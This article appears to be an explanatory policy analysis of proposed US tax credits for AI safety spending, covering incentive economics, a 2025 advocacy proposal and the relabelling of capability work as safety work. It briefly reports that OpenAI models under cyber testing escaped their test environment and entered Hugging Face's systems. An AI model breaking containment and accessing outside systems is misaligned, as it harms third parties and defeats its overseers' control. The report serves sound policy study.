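# Tax credits for AI safety and security spending

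## What a safety tax credit is and the problem it is meant to solve

A tax credit for AI safety is a proposed subsidy for companies that build AI systems. A company would subtract a share of its safety spending from its tax bill, so the public would pay part of the cost. Safety spending here includes robustness testing, which checks whether a system holds up under attack or in unusual conditions, and alignment research, which tries to make systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It also includes security and preparedness, where preparedness means testing for dangerous capabilities and planning the safeguards they would require. No country appears to have enacted a credit reserved for this work, though general research credits already cover some of it.

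The most complete proposals come from the United States. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* describes a 25 percent credit that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation drafted for Congress. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article, makes a safety credit one part of a larger tax plan. Both proposals rest on the claim that developers, left to themselves, spend less on safety than the public would want.

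### Why a developer may spend too little

When an AI system causes damage, much of it can fall on people who neither built nor bought the system. Economists call this external harm because it does not appear in the accounts of the firm that caused it. In a small example from July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models for offensive cyber skills when the models escaped their sealed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Hugging Face had no say in how much OpenAI spent on containment. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel are concerned with much larger losses, such as widespread malicious use or the loss of human control over AI. They argue that developers collect the rewards of powerful systems while the public bears the worst of the risk.

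Safety work can also be a poor investment for a developer even when it succeeds. A lab that develops a better way to inspect a model's reasoning and publishes it has paid for something its competitors can use for free. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, calls this the appropriability problem and notes that if safety attracts customers, a lab has a reason to keep its best methods secret, and the public loses the benefit of having every lab use them. Making firms pay for the damage they cause would address external harm, but it would not reward a lab for findings that its rivals copy.

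Developers do gain something from safety. OpenAI suffered losses of its own after the Hugging Face breach, including a two-week halt to some training. Customers may also pay for reliability. Arbel's hopeful example is Volvo, which gave away its three-point seat belt in 1959 and built a reputation on it. Ford had tried to sell belts as a $9 extra three years earlier and gained no competitive edge. Some developers also have a legal duty to look beyond their shareholders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, the company is a public benefit corporation and must weigh the interests of people materially affected by its conduct.

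Competition may weaken such a duty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same filing as playing down the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety, and as ruling out most slowing of development unless the whole industry joins in. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. In a formal model summarised in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, each firm shifts resources from safety to speed as more rivals enter. Haykel points to OpenAI's GPT-4o model in 2024. The company's preparedness team reportedly rushed the safety evaluations to keep a market advantage, and an analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's own limits for harmful persuasion. The case for a subsidy therefore holds even if developers care about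 preventing harm, as long as they do less for safety than the public would choose.

### How a credit changes the decision

Suppose a developer is considering a testing programme that costs $10 million. The programme would save the developer $8 million by preventing failures, and it would save outsiders $30 million. The total benefit to society would be $38 million, but the developer would not run the programme because its own savings would be less than the cost.

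A tax credit is subtracted from the tax a firm owes, so each dollar of credit saves the firm one dollar. Suppose a programme of safety tests costs a firm $10 million but is worth only $8 million to it. A 25 percent credit cuts the cost to $7.5 million. The firm now gains $500,000 by running the tests, so it runs them.

A deduction is much weaker. It comes off taxable income instead of off the tax itself, so at the US federal corporate rate of 21 percent a dollar of deduction saves 21 cents. In this example an ordinary deduction does not even change the decision, because the firm also pays tax on the money that the programme saves it. After tax the cost falls to $7.9 million and the saving to $6.32 million, and the firm still declines. (The rest of the example leaves income tax out.)

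Now put two more programmes beside the original one, each with the same cost and the same benefit to outsiders.

| Programme, each costing $10 million | Saves the firm | Saves outsiders | Credit needed | What a 25% credit does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly pays for itself | $8 million | $30 million | Above 20% | The firm runs it |
| Mostly protects others | $2 million | $30 million | Above 80% | Nothing |
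| Profitable already | $12 million | $30 million | None | Pays $2.5 million for work the firm would do anyway |

For the work to be worthwhile to the firm, the credit rate has to exceed one minus the ratio of the firm's saving to the cost. The $30 million saved by outsiders doesn't affect that threshold, and a programme would get the same 25 percent credit whether it saved the public $300 million or nothing. This is a serious weakness in using a flat credit to reduce external harm, because the credit prompts firms to do work that was already close to paying for itself but not work that benefits almost only other people. Raising the rate to 80 percent would prompt some of that work, but the government would then also pay most of the cost of everything else.

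Subsidising the profitable programme lowers the credit's additionality, which is the share of subsidised spending that would not have happened without the subsidy. A volume credit pays on all qualifying spending. Under a 25 percent volume credit, the developer spends $20 million on the two programmes and receives $5 million, but only $10 million of the spending is new, so additionality is one half. An incremental credit pays only on spending above a baseline, usually some measure of the firm's past spending. If the developer was already spending $10 million a year on the profitable programme, that sum becomes the baseline and the payment falls to $2.5 million, all of it for new work. However, in an industry whose budgets grow every year, a firm may exceed its baseline without changing its plans.

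Economists measure an industry's response to a credit by its price elasticity, the percentage by which spending rises when its after-tax cost falls by one percent. Suppose developers who together spend $100 million on safety receive a 25 percent volume credit. With an elasticity of 1, their spending rises by roughly 25 percent to $125 million. The credit then costs $31.25 million and produces $25 million of new work, or $1.25 of public money for each new dollar. That cost would be 75 cents with an elasticity of 2 and $2.75 with an elasticity of 0.4. In each case, most of the credit goes to companies for work they were already doing. The policy can still be worthwhile, even at $2.75, if each dollar of testing prevents several dollars of harm, as it does in the example above.

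These sums assume that the reported spending is real safety spending. Relabelling means reporting existing work under a subsidised heading without changing what anyone does. It costs the treasury money and distorts the evidence, because claimed spending jumps and the credit looks effective. AI developers would have plenty of room to relabel, because some work serves both safety and commercial ends. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully, for example, makes it both safer and a better product, and Arbel concedes that many safety benchmarks track general capability. Besides pointing to audits, *Catalytic Regulation* argues that developers already have all the incentive they need to improve capabilities, so elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy would make no economic sense. This argument addresses diversion but not relabelling, because a firm can relabel existing work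 simply by interpreting the form generously.

An ordinary credit is worth nothing this year to a company with no tax bill. If the credit is refundable, the government pays the company in cash for any part of the credit that exceeds its tax bill. Since some AI developers have run at a loss, Haykel suggests making the credit refundable or letting firms transfer it to others.

### What developers spend on safety now

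AI labs spend tens to hundreds of dollars on capability for every dollar they spend on safety, according to Eyal-Cohen and Arbel. There are too few public figures to confirm a ratio like that or to give a tax authority a baseline. Most of the available figures measure computing power, or "compute", but a credit would need figures in dollars.

The newest estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Safety work used about 6 percent of the company's research and development compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If the rest counted as capability work, the ratio of capability to safety compute would be about sixteen to one, near the bottom of the range that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel give.

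The figure is Anthropic's own estimate and covers eight days, from 13 to 20 July. The company says it plans to let outside evaluators check such numbers. It also cautioned that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute does not measure the whole safety effort, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The argument for counting compute anyway is that it is hard to hide. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic called it one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research.

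The share can be converted into dollars only roughly, to within an order of magnitude at best. R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026, and 6 percent of that is about $580 million. The true figure could well be higher, since work that uses little compute may still employ many people. The eight days in July also fall outside the half-year that the spending figure covers.

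People also disagree about what counts as safety work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a standard method for disclosures of this kind but admit that they cannot define capability work precisely. They count anything with a positive effect on capabilities as capability work, even if it also helps safety. A company that counted these mixed projects as safety work would report a larger safety share from the same activity, and a tax credit would give it a reason to do so.

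OpenAI's best-known figure is a promise it made on 5 July 2023, when it announced a new team, Superalignment, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort (Longterm Wiki keeps a copy of the announcement). In May 2024, after the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it, Fortune (2024) reported that the company had never kept the promise. About half a dozen people familiar with the team said that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, and that the team's compute never came close to 20 percent.

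According to Tech Brew's summary, *The New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that the team had received only around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. Arbel cites the figure as evidence that safety teams lose out even in companies with plenty of money.

The gap is probably real, but its size is less certain than the two percentages suggest. OpenAI pledged a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, which was a fixed amount. Later accounts often leave out the date, and Haykel writes only of 20 percent of the company's compute budget. AI companies have kept adding chips, so 1 or 2 percent of a later total would be a larger share of the 2023 amount. OpenAI also disputes what it promised. In a 2024 letter, it said it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the whole company over several years, and that it still upheld it. But the announcement reads more naturally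 as a promise to the team, since it introduced the team and the compute in the same sentence.

In August 2026, OpenAI said that a new monitoring system for its riskiest work adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of whatever it covers, and that it would not bill customers for this, as Constantin reported. That 20 percent is not the share of OpenAI's total compute that goes to safety. But a developer's safety costs can evidently come from running systems as well as from research, and a tax credit written for research alone might miss the running costs.

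A shortage of cash explains little of this. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash on hand at $131 billion. A credit for a company in that position would have to work as Arbel describes, by changing how a research director uses the next team of engineers or cluster of chips.

### Other tools for the same purpose

A government could instead require the work. Under a mandate, the developer in the example would run the $10 million programme at a net loss of $2 million, and the taxpayer would pay only for enforcement. A mandate could just as easily cover the programme that mostly protects others. However, the regulator has to know what to require, and Arbel argues that nobody yet knows enough about making models safe to write good standards. The regulator could get around this by requiring an amount of safety work instead of a particular method. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed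 a minimum share of compute for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers this plan among several others. Developers could relabel other work as safety research to meet the minimum, much as they could to claim a credit.

Arbel also favours incentives on political grounds, because American policymakers had little interest in mandates when *Catalytic Regulation* appeared in April 2026. That premise has since weakened. Wheatley noted that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown.

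Liability applies after harm has occurred. If the developer had to compensate outsiders in full, it would count their $30 million as its own and pay for all three programmes without a subsidy. Liability therefore fits the external-harm argument more closely than any other tool. But victims have to prove what caused their loss, and a firm cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters. A credit might strengthen liability, because practices that spread through a subsidy could become the standard of reasonable care, which Arbel describes as a powerful anchor in negligence law.

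With a direct grant, officials choose the project. They could offer a little over $8 million for the programme that mostly protects others and nothing for the one that is already profitable, which a flat credit cannot do. They could also fund universities and independent testers, and require publication. But officials must then judge technical proposals in a field where much of the expertise sits inside the companies. A credit leaves that judgement to the developer, which its supporters see as an advantage, but the developer will choose projects based on its own savings.

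IFP, a Washington think tank, suggests setting thresholds for the risk from automated AI research. A developer that crossed one would be rewarded for moving resources into safer work or into wider use of existing systems. Arbel would also give companies with a strong safety record preference in government purchasing. To address the copying problem, *Catalytic Regulation* proposes letting labs patent safety methods but requiring them to license those methods to rivals on fair terms for a modest royalty. The methods would then spread, and the labs would still earn something from them.

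## The 2025 proposal for a 25% AI security credit

In March 2025 Republicans in Congress were preparing a large tax and budget bill, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wanted it to include a safety credit. Axios reported that Republicans had almost no interest in new rules on AI, so a financial incentive would probably win their support more easily. ARI set out the proposed terms in a two-page memo, *AI Security Tax Incentive*, and Haykel's longer explainer adds some detail.

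### The terms

A developer would receive a credit worth 25 percent of its spending on qualifying research. In return, it would have to spend more than it had the year before, publish its findings, and maintain a public safety framework. ARI meant the credit to complement existing research incentives in the tax code.

Eight areas of research would qualify:

- AI governance, meaning oversight frameworks and risk management
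- AI security, meaning protection against attacks and unauthorised access
- AI safety, meaning robustness and fail-safe mechanisms
- alignment
- transparency, meaning ways to interpret and explain what a model does
- bias and fairness
- data privacy
- human-AI collaboration, meaning better ways for people and AI systems to work together

In the safety framework, a developer would explain how it assesses risks, secures its models, maintains human oversight and responds to incidents. Haykel adds "if-then" statements, which name the action a developer will take when a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Haykel notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had such frameworks, so the condition would have required little extra from the most likely claimants. ARI also left out recapture, which takes back a tax benefit if a firm later fails a condition. Under the terms as written,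 a developer could keep the credit even if it disregarded its own framework the following year.

The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the credit. They could consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Federal Trade Commission on definitions but would not have to. The credit would expire after ten years. ARI reasoned that firms need time to plan their investments and that an expiry date would encourage a review as the technology changed.

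Haykel also made a national security argument, perhaps aimed at the same Republican audience. Many American developers and officials favour an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies controls the most advanced AI and keeps it from authoritarian rivals. Haykel accepts that this may be necessary but argues that trying to stay ahead directs even more money to capability. On this view, a safety credit would help the United States keep control of the systems it was racing to build.

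### A credit or an exemption

Haykel illustrates the proposal with a fictional developer called Matrix, which earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel describes 25% of that spending, or $10 million, as the "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income, which makes it an exemption that works like a deduction.

Without relief, Matrix would owe 21 percent of $1 billion, or $210 million. A $10 million credit would reduce the bill to $200 million. Exempting $10 million of income instead would reduce it to $207.9 million, which is 21 percent of $990 million. Matrix would then save $2.1 million, or 5.25 percent of what it spent on the research.

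The memo clearly proposes a 25 percent tax credit, and Haykel offers the exemption only as an example of how the relief could work. Congress would have had to choose between them when drafting the law. The exemption, worth 5.25 percent, would have been too small to cover the shortfall even on the $10 million testing programme, which nearly pays for itself.

### What counts as spending more than last year

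When a developer spends more than it did the previous year, the spending condition leaves open whether the 25 percent credit applies to the full amount or only to the increase.

ARI's wording suggests that the credit would cover all qualifying spending, not only the increase over the previous year. The memo lists the baseline as a condition for qualifying, and in the Matrix example Haykel applies the 25 percent to the full $40 million without mentioning the previous year. But Haykel also writes that the condition ensures the credit rewards new investment instead of subsidising existing investment, which would be true only if the credit covered just the increase.

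Suppose the credit covers all of Matrix's safety spending, and Matrix spent exactly $40 million last year. It would receive nothing if it spent $40 million again, but $10 million if it spent one dollar more. By adding a dollar each year, Matrix could collect about $100 million over the ten-year life of the credit for $55 of extra research. It might not even need to do the extra research, since relabelling a dollar of other work would also qualify it for the credit. A developer whose safety budget was growing anyway would have a 25 percent incentive to add more, but the government would also be paying for a quarter of what the developer already did.

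Paying only on the increase removes the jump and creates a different problem. An extra dollar of research this year earns 25 cents. It also raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which costs the developer 25 cents of next year's credit. At a 10 percent discount rate, losing 25 cents a year from now is equivalent to losing 22.7 cents today. The developer is therefore only 2.3 cents better off:

0.25 − 0.25 ÷ 1.10 = 0.023

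For a developer that keeps growing, the advertised 25 percent credit provides an incentive of about 2.3 percent. The incentive is the same for a permanent increase in spending. Matrix would receive 25 cents once for committing to spend an extra dollar every year, a commitment with a present cost of $11 at a 10 percent discount rate. The incentive would return to 25 percent only in the credit's last year, when extra spending could no longer reduce a later credit. If the relief were also an exemption rather than a credit, the incentive before the last year would fall to about half a cent per dollar.

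The moving baseline also rewards erratic budgets. A developer that alternates between $40 million and $60 million would collect $5 million every second year, while one that spends a steady $50 million would get nothing for the same total. The credit would also discourage research in years when a developer spends less than its baseline. An extra dollar would earn no credit that year and, if the developer expects to increase its spending the following year, would reduce the following year's credit by 25 cents.

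Congress could avoid most of this by fixing the baseline at what each developer spent before the law passed. The table shows a developer that spent $30 million in the year before the credit began and $40 million, $50 million and $50 million in the next three years.

| How the 25% credit works | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays on all spending if it exceeds last year's | $10 million | $12.5 million | $0 | $22.5 million |
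| Pays on the increase over last year | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $0 | $5 million |
| Pays on spending above a fixed $30 million | $2.5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $12.5 million |

Over the three years, the developer spends $50 million more than if it had stayed at $30 million. Only with the fixed baseline does it receive credits worth exactly 25 percent of that increase. It also still receives a credit in the third year, when it maintains its larger programme without expanding it.

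A fixed baseline would become outdated, however, as the industry's budgets grew. Congress could instead set the baseline at a share of each year's total research and development spending, such as 6 percent, which is close to the share of compute that Anthropic reported for safety. An extra dollar of safety research would then raise the baseline by only 6 cents and earn a credit of 23.5 cents. An extra dollar of capability research would reduce the credit by 1.5 cents, which is consistent with ARI's aim of narrowing the gap between the two. Either version would need a rule for new companies and trustworthy records of past spending, because developers would gain from understating it.

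### Which research the credit would favour

ARI's list is broad for good reasons. Biased decisions and leaked personal data also harm people outside the company. A narrow credit would leave the IRS to decide whether a project on reading a model's internal workings belongs to alignment or to transparency, a distinction of little use.

A flat credit is a problem because the areas differ greatly in how profitable they already are. Research on human-AI collaboration is often hard to distinguish from product design. Privacy work helps win business customers. Haykel defines fairness as ensuring that all users enjoy comparable benefits. That could include making a chatbot work better in more languages, which would enlarge its market. A flat 25 percent credit does most to encourage work that nearly pays for itself, so developers would have reason to expand these areas first.

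The baseline would not prevent this because it applies to total spending. Suppose Matrix spends $20 million on alignment and $20 million on everything else on the list. It could cut alignment to $10 million, raise the rest to $31 million and still qualify, because its total would have risen by $1 million. A separate baseline for alignment and security, or a higher rate for them, would make that shift less attractive.

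The list is broad but does not explicitly include tests for dangerous capabilities. The omission is odd because ARI cites OpenAI's rushed evaluation of GPT-4o as one of two events that justify the credit. Such tests might qualify as risk management or safety research, but developers would not know until the Treasury issued its definitions.

The publication rule is the strongest part of the proposal. It suits the copying problem, since the public would pay part of the cost and receive the findings. Publication would also help expose relabelling, because outsiders could see what the money had funded. Haykel says third parties could use the published work to judge whether the credit is producing meaningful research.

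But if keeping a method secret is worth more to a developer than the credit, it will do the work without claiming. That could easily happen with an incentive of 2.3 percent. Some security findings should also stay secret, since a full account of how a company protects its models would help anyone trying to steal them. ARI therefore allowed redactions and left the agencies to set the standards. The agencies would have to reject papers with nothing useful left in them without forcing developers to publish details that would help attackers, and a tax authority has little experience of either task.

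### A smaller subsidy and a longer list of doubts

*Tax incentives for AI safety*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested a simpler subsidy. A developer would deduct the cost of safety work as usual and then deduct another 50 percent of it. On a researcher's salary of $200,000, the extra deduction would be $100,000, which would save the developer $21,000 at a 21 percent tax rate. That subsidy is 10.5 percent of the cost, twice what Matrix would get from the exemption and less than half of a 25 percent credit. To match the credit, the extra deduction would have to be about 119 percent of the cost.

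The post ends by doubting the idea, mainly because the rewards for better capabilities could be orders of magnitude larger than any tax benefit, so labs would keep their safety budgets where they were and keep the money. This objection is too broad, since a credit can tip a safety project that was already close to worthwhile without matching the whole profit from a new model. It has more force when a developer is short of chips or skilled people, because a safety project then means giving up whatever they would otherwise have produced. If a team could create $30 million of value by improving a product and $8 million by testing it, a $2.5 million credit will not make testing the better choice.

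The author also suspected that talent was scarcer than money. If so, much of a credit could go into higher pay for the few qualified researchers, at least until more people had trained. ARI's proposal does not address this, though a developer might still use the credit to buy more computing power for its existing researchers.

ARI addresses some of the other objections. The author suggested requiring a minimum level of spending, and ARI's baseline attempts roughly that. The author also worried that loss-making labs could not use the relief, which Haykel would solve by making the credits refundable or transferable. The author expected the IRS to need specialist departments or to hand most of the work to NIST, and ARI's optional consultation looks limited by comparison. Both schemes are equally open to the complaint that they reward spending whether or not it makes anything safer. The author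 called the idea not promising so far and wondered whether direct funding or a plain requirement would work better.

### What Congress did

Republicans passed their bill under budget reconciliation, which required no Democratic votes. Senate rules require provisions in such a bill to be primarily fiscal, according to Accounting Today's *AI regulation ban tucked into GOP tax bill*. A tax credit fits that rule more easily than a safety mandate would, although the credit's publication and framework conditions might have drawn a challenge.

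The version of the bill that the House passed on 22 May 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. ARI joined about 140 organisations in urging Congress to reject the ban, as it noted in *Tax Bill Preempting State AI Laws Passes House*. The Senate removed the ban before President Trump signed the law on 4 July, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025).

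The safety credit did not make it into the law either. Neither the Senate Finance Committee staff's section-by-section summary nor the Congressional Research Service guide *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (Cilluffo, Buffie et al., 2025) lists such a provision.

Congress did help AI companies in other ways. Since 2022 firms had had to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years, and the new law let them take it all at once. At a 10 percent discount rate, deducting the full amount immediately is worth about 3.5 percent of the spending, compared with five equal annual deductions starting in the year of the research. That is more than the 2.3 percent a growing developer would have gained from ARI's credit if it covered only increases in spending, and it applies to capability research as much as to safety research. Congress also raised the tax credit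 for semiconductor factories from 25 to 35 percent, as Cilluffo and colleagues note.

The law also included more than $1 billion in direct spending on the federal government's own use of AI, according to Mintz's *President Trump Signs Law with Over $1 Billion of AI Funding* (2025). The Emerging Technology Observatory's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404* describes a section that provides $150 million for AI models in science and engineering, including early work on self-improving models.

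No bill since then appears to have revived ARI's credit. Two later measures combine AI with tax credits, but the credits are for training workers. The *AI Workforce Training Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduced in February, would give employers a tax credit for 30 percent of the cost of teaching staff about AI, up to $2,500 per employee a year. BillTrack50 lists it as still in committee. The April text of the American Leadership in AI Act (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) includes a "New Collar Jobs" credit for employees' cybersecurity education.

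The main safety bills propose regulation instead. In early December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three serious proposals for governing frontier AI: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues mention no tax incentive in any of the three.

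ARI's priorities have also changed. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory, independent audits. They described these as the minimum for a federal law and did not ask for a tax credit. ARI may still support one, but it no longer offers incentives as the politically easier substitute for rules.

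### The odds of a tax break tied to audits

A government could also reserve a tax break for companies whose models pass an outside inspection. This would partly meet the objection that ARI's credit rewards spending rather than results. In September 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025), which collected predictions from several thousand volunteers and experts, asked whether the United States or the United Kingdom would enact such a law before 2029. Only a national law that explicitly tied the tax incentive to an independent security audit of a company's AI models would count. ARI's credit would not have counted, because it required no audit.

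The latest available forecast, from around February 2026, put the chance at 20 percent. It appeared on one participant's page of *Forecasted Questions*, beside that participant's own estimate of 30 percent. RAND has since closed the programme, so the forecast will not be updated.

The 20% figure now looks too high. When RAND posed the question, no bill of this kind had got beyond a proposal, and American policy has since moved towards getting audits without paying for them. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If audits become routine, Congress will have less reason to offer a tax break for them.

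## The Eyal-Cohen and Arbel plan: credits, buyer incentives and repayment after failures

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose three tax measures, whereas ARI proposed a single credit for developers. Developers would get a credit for safety research, customers would get a tax reduction for buying certified AI services, and developers whose systems proved unsafe would have to repay tax benefits they had received. The repaid money would pay for public safety work.

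An earlier draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), also included escalating tax penalties for developers that failed to meet safety standards. Those penalties would have funded the public research, according to the abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*. The abstract of the 2026 article no longer lists them. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel may have dropped the penalties because they now argue that the usual tools for making labs bear their own risks are largely unavailable, since people think those tools would hold back only American firms.

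Without the penalties, the plan does less about harm to others. Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron who reviewed the draft, explains that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel modelled the penalties on Pigouvian taxes, which charge a firm for the damage it does to others. Such a tax can rise with the damage and apply to any developer, whereas recapture is limited to the credits a developer received, so one that never claimed any owes nothing. If a system did $1 billion of damage and its developer had collected $40 million in credits, recapture would cost the developer 4 cents per dollar of damage.

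### The research credit

The developer would choose its projects, add up its spending and claim the credit on its tax return. The IRS could examine the claim afterwards. In the 2025 draft, eligible spending included alignment research, testing against attacks, work on explaining how a model reaches its decisions, and training staff in secure design. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would begin with broad categories that an auditor can check, then refine them as the field matures. Narotzki reports their reasoning that AI safety has no clear endpoint like the approval of a drug, but that waiting for perfect measures would favour capability work.

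The draft also proposed letting developers deduct safety research faster than capability research. The 2025 tax law lets firms deduct all domestic research costs immediately, so this proposal would now give safety research little advantage. To favour safety research through deductions, Congress would have to slow the deduction for capability research or let firms deduct more than the full cost of safety research.

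Arbel expects the credit to change a lab's culture as well as its costs, by strengthening the position of staff who already argue for safety. *Catalytic Regulation* cites the American nuclear industry as a precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own body to spread safety norms before regulators had codified them. But the industry was responding to a frightening accident, and Arbel mentions no subsidy. The example shows that safety culture can come before regulation, but not that a tax credit can create it.

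### Can anyone tell safety work from capability work?

The research credit depends on someone being able to recognise safety work. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, studied a closely related question: whether common safety benchmarks measure anything that ordinary progress in AI would not improve anyway. (A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks.)

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and broad knowledge, and put the tests on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most. Each model's position on that combination became its capability score, which captured about 71 percent of the variation in the models' results. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation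 between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order, zero means no relationship and minus 100 percent means the reverse order.

For comparison, the general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 percent as low. The table gives some of their results. All the benchmarks are scored so that higher means safer, so a negative correlation means more capable models did worse.

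| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting prompts that another AI wrote to defeat its safeguards | TAP | −42.8% |
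| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability and training compute. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a capability gain as a safety gain.

A high correlation mainly raises doubts about a tax credit's additionality. A developer that trains a larger model for commercial reasons will probably do better on ETHICS and TruthfulQA, so a better score is poor evidence that the credit made a difference. The case for a subsidy is stronger for problems with negative correlations. Ordinary development seems to make them worse, so public money spent on them is less likely to fund work that would have happened anyway.

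The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of topic. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it reports 70 percent confidence. In chat models, one common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while another, RMS calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1 percent. The Brier score combines calibration with a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so a developer could report better "calibration" just by making its model more accurate.

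A correlation across many models still doesn't show whether a particular project is safety work. A new technique might raise one model's TruthfulQA score without changing its other abilities. In a discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, one of the safetywashing researchers pointed out that when models' scores on a benchmark barely differ, a targeted improvement could stand out even if the correlation is high. An auditor would therefore do better to ask for tests of the same model before and after the work, though Ren and colleagues warn that researchers tend to abandon such controls once a benchmark becomes popular.

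Later studies support the concern and complicate it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on ethics and bias benchmarks correlated more closely with capability than with scores on other benchmarks with the same label. One version of BBQ, a well-known bias test, seemed to measure reasoning more than bias, yet it is often the only bias result that developers report when they release a commercial model. These patterns held for models from both before and after October 2024.

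Some tests do separate safety from capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. Ren and colleagues found that tests of what models tend to do were less correlated with capability than a test of moral knowledge. A credit could give more weight to such tests, but the IRS would need someone to check each one, because Ren and colleagues found that intuition is a poor guide to which tests separate safety from capability.

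### Attestation, audits and relabelling

Arbel accepts that the difficulty of separating safety work from capability work is the most serious objection to the credit. The plan would address this through audits and attestation, in which someone formally vouches for a claim. Developers would have to keep detailed records of their safety work. The IRS would draw on its experience with existing research credits and use emerging industry benchmarks to help judge whether the work was genuine.

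An audit of this kind can show that a developer paid certain researchers and used certain chips. It is harder to show what the work was for, and benchmarks have the problem that Ren and colleagues found. Documentation would be more useful if the developer had to write part of it in advance, stating which risk a project should reduce and how to tell if it had failed. The IRS would also need technical help, since Narotzki notes that tax officials may lack the expertise to evaluate claims about AI. Outside safety auditors could provide some, but they would have a reason to be lenient if developers chose and paid them.

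Arbel also answers that diverting a modest subsidy to capability work would be irrational, but this doesn't address relabelling existing work as safety research, which could be very profitable. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year training models to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Many researchers would call some of this alignment. If the developer reports $200 million of it as safety research and the credit is 25 percent, as in ARI's proposal, it receives $50 million for work it was already doing.

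The risk of an audit may not deter this. The standard US penalty for a careless or substantial understatement of tax is 20 percent of the unpaid amount. If the IRS rejected the whole claim, the developer would return the $50 million and pay a further $10 million. Leaving aside interest and legal fees, the claim has a positive expected value as long as the chance of rejection is below about 83 percent:

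50 × (1 − p) − 10 × p > 0, so p < 50 ÷ 60

If the developer had a reasonable argument that the work was alignment, it might escape the penalty altogether.

Arbel also expects damage to a company's reputation to discourage abuse. This works only if people find out about the abuse, and US tax returns are confidential. A publication rule like ARI's would make this deterrent much stronger.

Even without a tax credit, there are signs that capability work is being relabelled as safety work. The BBQ benchmark includes one set of questions as a control, and scores on that set had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had nonetheless reported results on it as a safety metric. They also suggest that researchers describe capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers, though they did not measure how often this happens.

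The size of the subsidy does not support Arbel's argument either. A credit large enough to change what a research director does with the next team of engineers is probably also large enough to justify the few hours of an accountant's time needed to relabel other work as safety spending. Arbel is probably right that a safety credit would not set off a wave of secret capability research. The more likely failure is that the public pays for work companies already planned to fund.

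### The discount for buyers

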